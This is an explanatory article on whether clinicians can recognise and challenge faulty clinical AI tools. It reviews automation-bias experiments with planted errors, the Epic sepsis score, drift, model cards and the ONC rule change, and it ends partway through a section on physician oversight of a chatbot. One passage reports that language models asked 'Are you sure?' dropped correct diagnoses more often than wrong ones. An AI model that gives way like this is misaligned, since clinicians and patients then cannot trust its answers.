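# How clinicians can recognise and challenge faulty AI: support, authority, telling patients and independent review

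## What does it mean to challenge a clinical AI tool?

Clinical AI tools are software that produces predictions, classifications, recommendations or drafts, called outputs, for use in a patient's care. Some tools learned their behaviour from past records, and others follow rules that people wrote. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate and to look for strokes on brain scans. Clinics use them to write up consultations, and public care programmes use them to work out how much help a disabled person gets. Outputs are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who notices the error, disagrees and acts. Patients and professionals have started to ask whether clinicians are in a position to do that.

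For *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025), of the University of Bristol's Centre for Ethics in Medicine, asked 42 people what guidance for professionals who use AI should contain. Their 76-question online survey ran from 14 May to 14 June 2024. Nineteen respondents were patients, 13 were health professionals (mostly doctors), and most of the rest were academics. They rated six themes and 15 draft items of guidance on a scale that went up to "essential", and could explain each rating in their own words.

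One draft item was that professionals will challenge, mitigate or reject an output that is unfair to groups or individuals. Twenty-nine people called it essential and another seven called it important. However, some respondents asked how professionals would recognise a problem with an AI tool, whether they would have the authority to challenge it, and whether they would have to notify patients when that happened. The comments also included a suggestion that professionals would need clear processes and an independent body to support them.

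So small a pilot can show that a worry exists and how people put it. It can't show how common the worry is, and Smith and Ives, who recruited through social media and existing networks, make no claim that it does. They also don't say how many people raised each question, so the call for an independent body may have come from a single respondent. The ratings need some care too, because people were marking statements that the researchers had drafted, and hardly anyone is going to mark "preventing patient harm" as unimportant. (One respondent did.)

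Later consultations raised similar concerns. In February 2026 the Bristol pair held a workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's regulators of health professionals. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, record attendees asking how professionals will know that something is wrong, and whether employers would allow them to take a tool out of service. Professionals who use AI were absent because the organisers had left them for a separate event. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body set up in September 2025 by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, consulted far more widely. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Commission's *Research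 Engagement Report* links trust to people's ability to understand and challenge AI-supported decisions. This is better evidence that the concern is widespread, but the Commission asked about regulation in general, so the number of participants doesn't show how many people want an independent body.

### Four kinds of tool

A risk score is a number calculated from a patient's records. A common hospital example is the score used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software alerts staff when the score passes a set threshold.

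Image-reading software marks a scan or photograph as normal or suspicious. In one of the workshop's invented scenarios, a hospital's software flags a tumour on a CT scan where the radiographer sees only clear tissue. The software gives no explanation and may detect changes before a person can see them, so the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the software or the radiographer is wrong.

Some clinical AI tools write notes and messages for a clinician to sign. The most common is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Ben, 2026) cites one health system where more than 10,000 doctors took up these scribes and used them 2.5 million times within a year. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, has opened an investigation into these tools in hospitals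 (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption*, 2026).

An allocation algorithm shares out care. A typical one uses a disabled person's questionnaire answers to calculate how many hours of paid home help the programme will fund.

Clinical AI tools differ in how their mistakes come to light. Anyone who was in the room can compare a drafted note with what people said, and the patient is often best placed to do so. A second radiologist can look at the same scan. A risk score is a forecast, so it may not be proved wrong until hours later, when the patient is very sick. With an allocation algorithm, there may be no fact to check, because people can agree on every answer in the questionnaire and still disagree about how much help those answers should entitle someone to. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues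 that a language model prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even when the clinical facts are the same. On this view, a challenge may concern the tool's objective as well as its result.

### Faulty outputs and faulty tools

The difference between a faulty output and a faulty tool matters, but people often confuse them. A faulty output is wrong or unsuitable for one patient, while a faulty tool errs repeatedly or in a pattern, either for everyone or for one group.

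Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool correctly flags. A tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent misses one in ten of these patients even when it works as advertised, so a single miss doesn't show that the tool is faulty. A false alarm is a flag on a patient who doesn't have the condition. Lowering the score needed to trigger a flag catches more patients with the condition but also causes more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer patients.

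Some tools miss many cases and also raise many false alerts. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a score built into a widely used electronic record system. Ben recounts that when researchers at an academic medical centre tested it, they found it had missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all inpatients. To illustrate, if 70 of every 1,000 inpatients had sepsis, the score would catch about 23 of them and miss 47. It would raise 180 alerts, about 157 of them false. A nurse on such a ward would reasonably come to doubt the alerts, but that doubt would not help identify the 47 patients who never triggered one.

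A tool can also perform well on average but badly for one group. In another workshop scenario, a skin-screening tool rates a changing patch on a darker-skinned patient's arm as low concern. The patch is an early melanoma, and an audit finds that the developer trained the tool mostly on pictures of lighter skin. In a third scenario, a monitor designed for adults detects no problem in a four-year-old whose heart rate would be normal for an adult but is too low for a child. That output is faulty, even though the monitor may work well for adults.

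A tool can get worse even if nobody alters it. Drift is a change in a tool's performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the practice around it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a voice scribe that nobody has updated for a while and that fails to capture the name of a new drug. Updates bring a separate problem because they change the tool itself, so a hospital's checks on the old version are only weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Epic's replacement for its sepsis model was better at distinguishing sick patients from well ones, but its performance varied markedly between institutions.

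Smith and Ives plan to add an item to their guidance that directs professionals to understand drift and to allow for it when deciding whether to use a tool on each patient. An attendee at the later workshop thought it unfair to expect this of clinicians, and the attendee seems to have the stronger case. A doctor can know that the hospital has changed its scanner or started to prescribe a new drug, but she can't measure a fall in the tool's sensitivity from the handful of cases she sees.

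Even a competent person can accept an output that is plainly wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. To measure it, experimenters choose outputs they know are wrong and show them to clinicians. Automation bias differs from ignorance because the clinician has the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight.

### Three levels of challenge

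A challenge can mean overriding one output, reporting a pattern of errors, or asking for the tool's suspension. Several parties affect what happens next. The developer builds and maintains the tool. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or agency that puts it into use, and it often chooses settings such as the alert threshold. The clinician uses the output, which affects the patient's care. Bodies such as the MHRA, or the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, regulate products, while bodies such as the UK's General Medical Council regulate the people who use them. Some tools fall outside the product rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes MHRA guidance that certain voice products, meant only to transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician's review, are not medical devices under the current framework.

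Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and had a bowel operation two days ago. The ward's sepsis score puts her at low risk, but her nurse finds her newly confused and breathing fast, and calls the doctor on duty. The doctor examines Ruth, sends blood for testing and checks the score's inputs. One input is her pulse, but Ruth takes a beta blocker, a heart drug that slows the pulse. The doctor decides to treat her for sepsis.

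This is an override, a decision that goes against the tool's output. To justify it, the doctor needs good reason to suspect sepsis in Ruth, but she doesn't have to show that the software is defective. On paper, at least, the decision is hers as the treating clinician. She has to make it quickly, because studies that Ben cites associate each hour's delay in giving antibiotics with higher mortality. Wrongly trusting the low score could kill Ruth, whereas wrongly overriding it would give her antibiotics she didn't need, so the doctor would need much more evidence to withhold treatment despite an alert.

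Some overrides take almost no judgement. *From chat to act*, a paper on AI agents in rheumatology, gives the example of a clinician blocking a suggested antibiotic that conflicts with the patient's recorded allergies. In less obvious cases, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that the clinician check the inputs, the tool's intended use and whether its output fits the examination, and get a second opinion if the stakes justify it. Asking the tool itself is a poor substitute for these checks. In a test of ten large language models on written cases, asking "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy overall because the models changed more right answers than wrong ones.

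Ruth recovers, and the doctor begins to wonder whether the score has missed other patients on beta blockers. She can't rely on her memory, because she will remember the misses and forget the cases the score caught. She asks the hospital to pull the records of the last ten patients on the ward who took beta blockers and developed sepsis, and finds that the score missed six. The developer advertises a sensitivity of 80 per cent. If that figure held for these patients, each would have had a one-in-five chance of being missed, so Ruth's case alone was very weak evidence against the tool. Six or more misses out of ten, however, would happen by chance only about six times in a thousand.

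That is enough for a report, which needs a different kind of authority from the override. Any member of staff can raise the concern, but only the deployer can assemble the records, and the developer will usually have to examine the model. The work takes days or weeks, though it need not always wait for statistics. Ben proposes that the institution should have to respond when a single case of serious harm follows a missed alert, when a monitored error rate crosses a limit fixed in advance, or when an update may affect performance.

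Suspending the score would also affect everyone else on the ward. It may be helping staff catch sepsis in patients with no heart trouble whom a busy night shift would otherwise overlook. A doctor who asks for suspension is claiming that patients would be safer without the score, and needs evidence of how they would fare without it as well as evidence of the fault. The hospital might instead switch the score off only for patients on beta blockers, or change the threshold. The doctor can ask for any of these changes, but the hospital's management makes the decision or, if the fault affects more than one hospital, the developer or the regulator does.

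A hospital that waits for proof before withdrawing a tool may harm more patients in the meantime. In the Bristol pilot, 38 of the 42 respondents thought it essential to take a tool out of service on suspicion of a risk of harm that nobody can mitigate, and one wrote that being "just suspected" was enough. Another objected that every drug has side effects, some of them unavoidable, and that a higher bar for AI could shut down systems with many benefits. That objection is good when somebody has measured the benefits, but much weaker for a tool like the first Epic score, which hospitals were using because of performance claims that an outside test then overturned.

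A challenge at one level can also hinder a challenge at another. A doctor who overrides a bad score without telling anyone protects her patient, but staff on the next ward don't learn of the problem. One workshop attendee wanted staff to record every discrepancy between professional and tool and notify the manufacturer, who could then see whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern. Even a complete log of overrides would be hard to interpret. On a ward with constant false alarms, a doctor may dismiss an alert because she judged the tool to be wrong about this patient, or only because she had stopped looking at the alerts. Unless she gave a reason at the time, the hospital will struggle to tell which.

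## How often do clinicians notice that an AI output is wrong?

Researchers measure how often clinicians notice wrong AI outputs by planting errors in some of the outputs and counting how many clinicians still get the case right. A hospital's override log can't be used for this because it doesn't show which of the accepted outputs were wrong. Clinicians often miss planted errors, and in some experiments most of them do. The figures vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on what else the clinician can use to judge the case.

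### The experiments of 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign to probable cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

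Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones, so even they misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, which in a real clinic would mean further tests for healthy women.

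These numbers only roughly measure how often clinicians notice errors. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no readings without AI for comparison. A 2026 simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, uses a stricter test, counting an answer as automation bias only if it matches the wrong suggestion.

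In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, but the groups were too small to show that experts are unaffected by false marks.

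Radiologists in these experiments had little except the image and the suggestion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave more information to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases alone, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

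Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. That drop is serious but far smaller than the one among the mammogram readers, although the two experiments scored answers differently and can't be compared exactly. A clinician who sees a normal white cell count has evidence against a false prediction of pneumonia, but the radiologists had no equivalent.

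Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a model's bad reasoning, as the US Food and Drug Administration and others hope. Half of the participants saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray showing which parts of the image had driven the prediction. For the model biased by age, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, a sign of old age that is irrelevant to pneumonia. Accuracy with a biased model still fell by 9.1 points among participants who saw heatmaps. That was 2.3 points better than among those who didn't, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but they clearly didn't prevent the biased model from lowering accuracy. A heatmap marks an area without explaining why it matters, and Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand what the explanation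 is communicating.

Other work on image explanations is no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

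Written reasoning may help clinicians notice errors more than heatmaps do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with help from a language model, which presented its answer in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, whereas radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model listed possible diagnoses. One plausible reason is that radiologists can check each written step against the scan, while a heatmap only shows them where to look.

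### When the output is text

Clinicians who use a language model to draft replies to patients have to find and correct mistakes in the draft before the patient reads it, whereas the mammogram readers had to reach a diagnosis that the tool might distort.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's summary of the work, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The researchers then checked whether the doctors had edited out the errors by the time the replies were ready to "send". Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the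 errors adequately. If that range covers the four drafts, as it seems to, at least 65 per cent of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error.

The simulation did not include doctors writing their own replies for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI drafts lead to worse messages overall. Doctors may also have noticed some mistakes and thought them too minor to fix. But the simulation is some of the most direct evidence available on whether review works as a safety check, and review performed poorly.

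For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half, the control group, got the model's unaltered recommendations.

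Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the control group and 73.3 per cent in the group with planted errors, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors in the control group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent in the other group.

Those averages appear to cover all six cases, which would hide part of the effect, because half of the recommendations in the error group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the error group must have named the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with a planted error. On that assumption, most doctors reached the right diagnosis despite any given error, but nearly three in ten got a case wrong that they would otherwise have got right. NEJM Clinician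 reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors who were right never saw the error, and the errors probably reduced accuracy more among those who looked than the average suggests.

The 20-hour course wasn't enough to prevent the problem. All 44 doctors had taken it, so the trial doesn't show whether training helps.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, used a similar design but a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. This time both groups received the errors, and one group also saw warning cues, including a traffic light for each recommendation. The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Without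 an error-free group, the trial can't show how much harm the errors did, but it suggests that doctors without the cues missed some errors they had the knowledge to catch. That inference isn't certain, because a red light is itself evidence about the answer.

### What makes an error harder to catch

Seeing the output first can change what a clinician looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they fixed their gaze less often and for less time. They seem to have gathered less evidence in the first place, which isn't quite the usual picture of automation bias. Ruth's nurse was in a better position because she had the patient in front of her, whatever the sepsis score was.

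Clinicians who form a view before seeing an AI output can still be influenced by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents graded mammograms, then saw the AI output and could revise their assessments. Some changed a grade because the AI had, as intended, drawn attention to something they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A resident who becomes surer of a wrong grade is less likely to ask a colleague about it.

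Less experienced readers handled incorrect AI output less well in both of the imaging experiments that compared readers by experience. But experts can be misled too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even though the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. The review also describes a pathology assistant that improved performance overall but still misled readers on hard cases, where clinicians most want a second opinion.

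Omissions in notes are particularly hard to notice. A clinician can compare a wrong dose on the page with what she remembers prescribing, but nothing on the page prompts her to think of an allergy that the software left out. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that write clinical notes, makes this point and reports that consequential errors persist in simulations. It also reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent, the most encouraging result in this literature. Reviewers can evidently catch many of the errors that are visible in the text.

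In an Australian pilot, *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete the plans in 20 eye-clinic notes and compared them with what the doctors had written. They judged six of the model's 20 plans unsafe. For one patient, the doctor had booked an operation to remove a tube under general anaesthetic, but the model proposed a return to clinic in six months. In another case, the doctor had restarted two drugs, but the model wrote only "Continue. Monitor response." Both read like ordinary clinic plans, so only someone who knew the patient or reread the rest of the note would see what was missing. The researchers didn't test whether clinicians would catch these errors, but they worry about reviewers faced with large blocks of such text.

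The fluency of language models may explain some of this, and NEJM Clinician writes of a "fluency trap", but there is little evidence for the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. The Pakistani trial can't settle the matter because doctors in both groups read equally fluent text. A proper test would give clinicians the same wrong advice in confident and in halting prose.

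The same is largely true of time pressure. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, which gave the opinion that the usual shortage of time would compound the errors. Qazi and colleagues did impose a time limit, but it was the same for everyone and worked out at more than 12 minutes a case. Figures on note-editing are perhaps more persuasive. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients would spend an hour and a half a day editing, and would probably check the notes less carefully when a clinic ran late.

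### Who questions an output, and when

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed how clinicians check an AI tool, which accuracy scores don't measure. Their tool, AICare, estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a woman carrying twins or more will give birth early. It plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China, mostly kidney specialists and obstetricians but also nurses and students, each assessed five cases with the tool and five without. The researchers deliberately included cases that the tool had got wrong.

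In screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians, the nine seniors hovered over points on the risk curve to inspect the values about three and a half times as often as the three juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results about four times as often. Juniors tended to start their own analysis from the tool's summary, while seniors were more inclined to test it.

Clinicians usually challenged the tool when its output conflicted with medical knowledge. One chief physician distrusted it when it gave great weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought that made no sense. Another objected that the written summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Clinicians didn't always reject output they disagreed with. A doctor who normally watched albumin and potassium found that the tool emphasised sodium and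 a hormone instead, and said this would prompt her to check the literature. A resident pointed out that the tool could not detect signs such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that senior clinicians scrutinise the tool most closely when the right treatment is unclear. This is plausible, but the evidence is slight. It comes partly from four extra interviews, and the person who described the tool as a second medical opinion was a medical student.

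The study doesn't show whether the extra questioning caught more errors, because it gives no separate figure for the cases where the tool was wrong. It also reports accuracy for only eight clinicians. The five seniors' accuracy rose from 56 to 80 per cent with the tool, while the three juniors' fell from 73 to 60 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The tool alone scored 80 per cent on those cases, so the seniors might have done as well by agreeing with it every time. The finding on confidence is firmer. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, with no significant gain in accuracy to justify it.

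### Does regular use erode the skill?

Clinicians who rely on a tool every day may get less practice at the judgement they need to check it. Satheakeerthy and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which dependence weakens skill, which makes errors harder to see. Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about junior staff. Neither group measured this effect. The Chinese clinicians used AICare in a single session of little more than an hour, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

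Reviews that repeat the warning often rely on similar material. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) draws on viewpoint articles and surveys for its concern that fluent answers encourage trainees to accept them too early. A more ambitious study by Xin and colleagues, as described in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations and examined how their use of AI related to critical thinking. But that study was a survey, and students' accounts of their own critical thinking are a poor guide to whether they would spot a wrong output, because people who have lost a skill don't always know it.

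Short experiments can point the other way without settling the question. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they had access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose overall. This result doesn't show how they would perform a year later without the chatbot.

The AICare study illustrates why it is hard to tell whether using AI makes clinicians less able to catch its errors. Four of the five participants with no more than five years' experience already used AI frequently or daily, compared with two of the other eleven. If the less experienced clinicians question outputs less, that might be because they know less medicine, or because regular use has made them less inclined to check. Comparing the groups at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to test clinicians without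 the tool before and after months of use, alongside similar clinicians who never had it, and none of the planted-error experiments above did this. It is reasonable to think that AI erodes the ability to catch its errors, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that clinicians already miss them.

### How far the results carry over to practice

Errors planted in experiments are much more common than most real ones. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of their later suggestions wrong, Biro and colleagues put errors in 22 per cent of the drafts, and the two ChatGPT trials altered half of the recommendations. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often and so visibly, although the first Epic sepsis score stayed in use for a long time. The experiments therefore exaggerate how many patients would come to harm, because that depends on how often the tool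 is wrong. But they may well also overestimate how often clinicians notice errors, because someone who has just seen three bad recommendations has more reason to read the next one closely than someone who has seen 200 good ones.

Low stakes, however, may make simulations understate how often clinicians notice errors. No patient suffers if a volunteer in a simulation accepts a bad draft, and doctors who will have to answer for a decision presumably take more care. Real clinicians can also examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test. None of this is possible in a written case, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) observes that most of the randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases. On the other hand, participants in a simulation know they are being watched, and they don't have a full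 waiting room.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of tools. The sonographers' review found none that had given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. None of the experiments described here planted errors in a sepsis score or an allocation algorithm, where clinicians may have much less to check the output against.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. It is hard to tell from this whether they were more vigilant than the doctors in the Baltimore–Washington simulation, because the pilots commonly measured message length and the amount of editing, and a doctor can rewrite the greeting and shorten a paragraph without correcting wrong advice.

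## What would help clinicians recognise a faulty tool?

The experiments above tested whether clinicians notice a wrong output in a single case. A faulty tool is harder to recognise, because the evidence is spread across many patients' records and each clinician sees only a few of those patients.

Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent, so that it misses twice as many patients. A clinician who sees 20 patients with the condition each year would expect four misses instead of two. But even with an unchanged tool, she would see four or more misses in about 13 per cent of years by chance. In roughly one year in five, the worse tool would miss no more than two of her patients, so she would have no reason to suspect it. A hospital with 1,000 such patients a year would expect 200 misses instead of 100. Chance would not explain that increase, because an unchanged tool would nearly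 always miss between 70 and 130.

However, a hospital can count a miss only if somebody later finds it. A patient whom the tool passed as healthy may go home, get worse and turn up at another hospital, where nobody connects the two events. Suppose staff eventually find half of the misses. When the tool catches 900 patients and misses 100, the hospital knows of 950 cases and calculates a sensitivity of 95 per cent. After the decline, the tool catches 800 and misses 200, so the hospital knows of 900 cases and calculates 89 per cent. A manager who compared that with the advertised 90 per cent would conclude that the tool was fine, although its true sensitivity had fallen to 80 per cent.

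### Information before deployment

Clinicians would find some faults sooner if they knew where to look. Ruth's doctor had to work out for herself that a beta blocker could make the sepsis score falsely low. If the developer had disclosed that it had never tested the score on patients taking beta blockers, the doctor would have had a reason to distrust a low score before she met Ruth.

Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, imagine a company offering a hospital a tool that spots deteriorating patients. The sales team can point to published studies, regulatory approval and other hospitals that have bought the tool, and it offers a first-year discount. None of this shows whether the tool will be safe on the hospital's own wards. Good overall figures can hide failures in patients with several illnesses or from groups that were scarce in the training data. Staff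 may also start making diagnoses with a tool approved for triage. The article is an opinion piece and offers no trial evidence, but a hospital can easily raise these points with a developer.

The United States made some of this information compulsory for a short time. ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme for health-record software, issued a rule requiring developers of certified software to supply a "model card" for each predictive decision-support tool. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. The duty took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. It did not cover other companies selling AI tools for healthcare, although RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, agreed with record-system developers that the same transparency should apply to them.

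The duty ends on 28 December 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that ONC's new rule removes the requirements for model cards and for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept a requirement on user feedback, but only for "evidence-based" tools, roughly those that follow written clinical guidance. This excludes a sepsis score trained on past records. Developers may still have duties under their contracts, Food and Drug Administration rules or anti-discrimination law.

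When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to the National Law Review. ONC is right that the evidence is thin, since none of the experiments described earlier tested whether a model card helps anyone catch an error. But low readership among clinicians is a poor reason to drop the card, because the people who choose the tool and set its alert threshold need it most. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), which also reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

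Hospitals can still ask for the information when they buy a tool. CHAI, an industry coalition, has a model-card template with spaces for the intended use, the target patients, the settings to avoid, and the known risks and biases. A large hospital group can probably insist on a completed card, but a small clinic may have to take what the developer offers. Many of the capabilities that ONC no longer requires will now depend on contracts and market expectations, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). During the consultation, commenters warned that developers might bring back removed features as paid extras.

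A model card's usefulness also depends on the developer's honesty and competence. A card that repeated the claims made for the first Epic sepsis score would not have helped the hospitals that bought the score.

### Help at the point of use

The evidence that training helps clinicians recognise a faulty tool is weak. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour course, and clinicians in the chest X-ray research followed the system's wrong advice despite a warning that it was unreliable.

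Training on one particular tool seems more promising. Staff could learn which data the tool uses, which patients it works poorly for and how to report a problem. But a 20-hour course for 500 doctors would take 10,000 hours from patient care or other training, and an update to the tool can make part of the course out of date. No course would let a clinician who sees 20 cases a year tell whether the tool's sensitivity is 80 or 90 per cent.

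Displays of uncertainty direct the clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. A tool might show a probability with each output, or a red light when its confidence is low. The probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, which means that about 80 per cent of the outputs marked "80 per cent" are right. The 2026 trial, which used traffic lights and other cues, provides the best evidence so far that such displays can help. Explanations of how a tool reached its output look less promising, because the heatmaps helped little in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

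However, the confidence estimate can fail along with the tool. Software trained mostly on pictures of lighter skin may classify a melanoma on darker skin as harmless with high confidence, and the green light would make the error harder to catch. The same can happen after drift, when the clinic's patients no longer resemble those the developer used to calibrate the tool. A cautious developer could show a red light on half of the outputs, but clinicians would presumably learn to ignore it.

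Forming a view before seeing the AI's output should help clinicians avoid overlooking part of an image. A radiologist who has already searched the whole mammogram can't be steered away from part of it, as the readers in the eye-tracking experiment seem to have been. She can still change her mind for the worse after seeing the output, as some of the radiology residents seem to have done. Those residents all saw the AI's output second, so we can't tell from the study whether that order led to fewer errors than seeing it first.

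If a hospital saves the view a clinician forms before she sees the tool's output, it also has a record of every case where her independent view differed from that output. But she has to do the whole task herself every time, so the tool saves her no work. The method also doesn't suit every tool. A doctor can decide what a reply to a patient should say before she opens the tool's draft, but a sepsis alert usually reaches her before she has thought about that patient at all.

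### Time to review

Hospitals often rely on a clinician's final check to make a tool safe. Habli and colleagues point out that the clinician must then either check everything, which repeats much of the work the tool was supposed to save, or check less and rely on trust built up over time. Protected time would at least make it possible to check everything, but it would leave less time for seeing patients, so a hospital that bought the tool to clear a waiting list will be reluctant to provide it.

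Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of this in which a doctor reviews a chatbot's work after the consultation. Patient actors held text consultations with a Google chatbot, which took a history but was told not to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor later read these alongside the full transcript, made edits, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The actors went through the same 60 scenarios with a group of junior doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors didn't know whether a person or the chatbot had taken the history.

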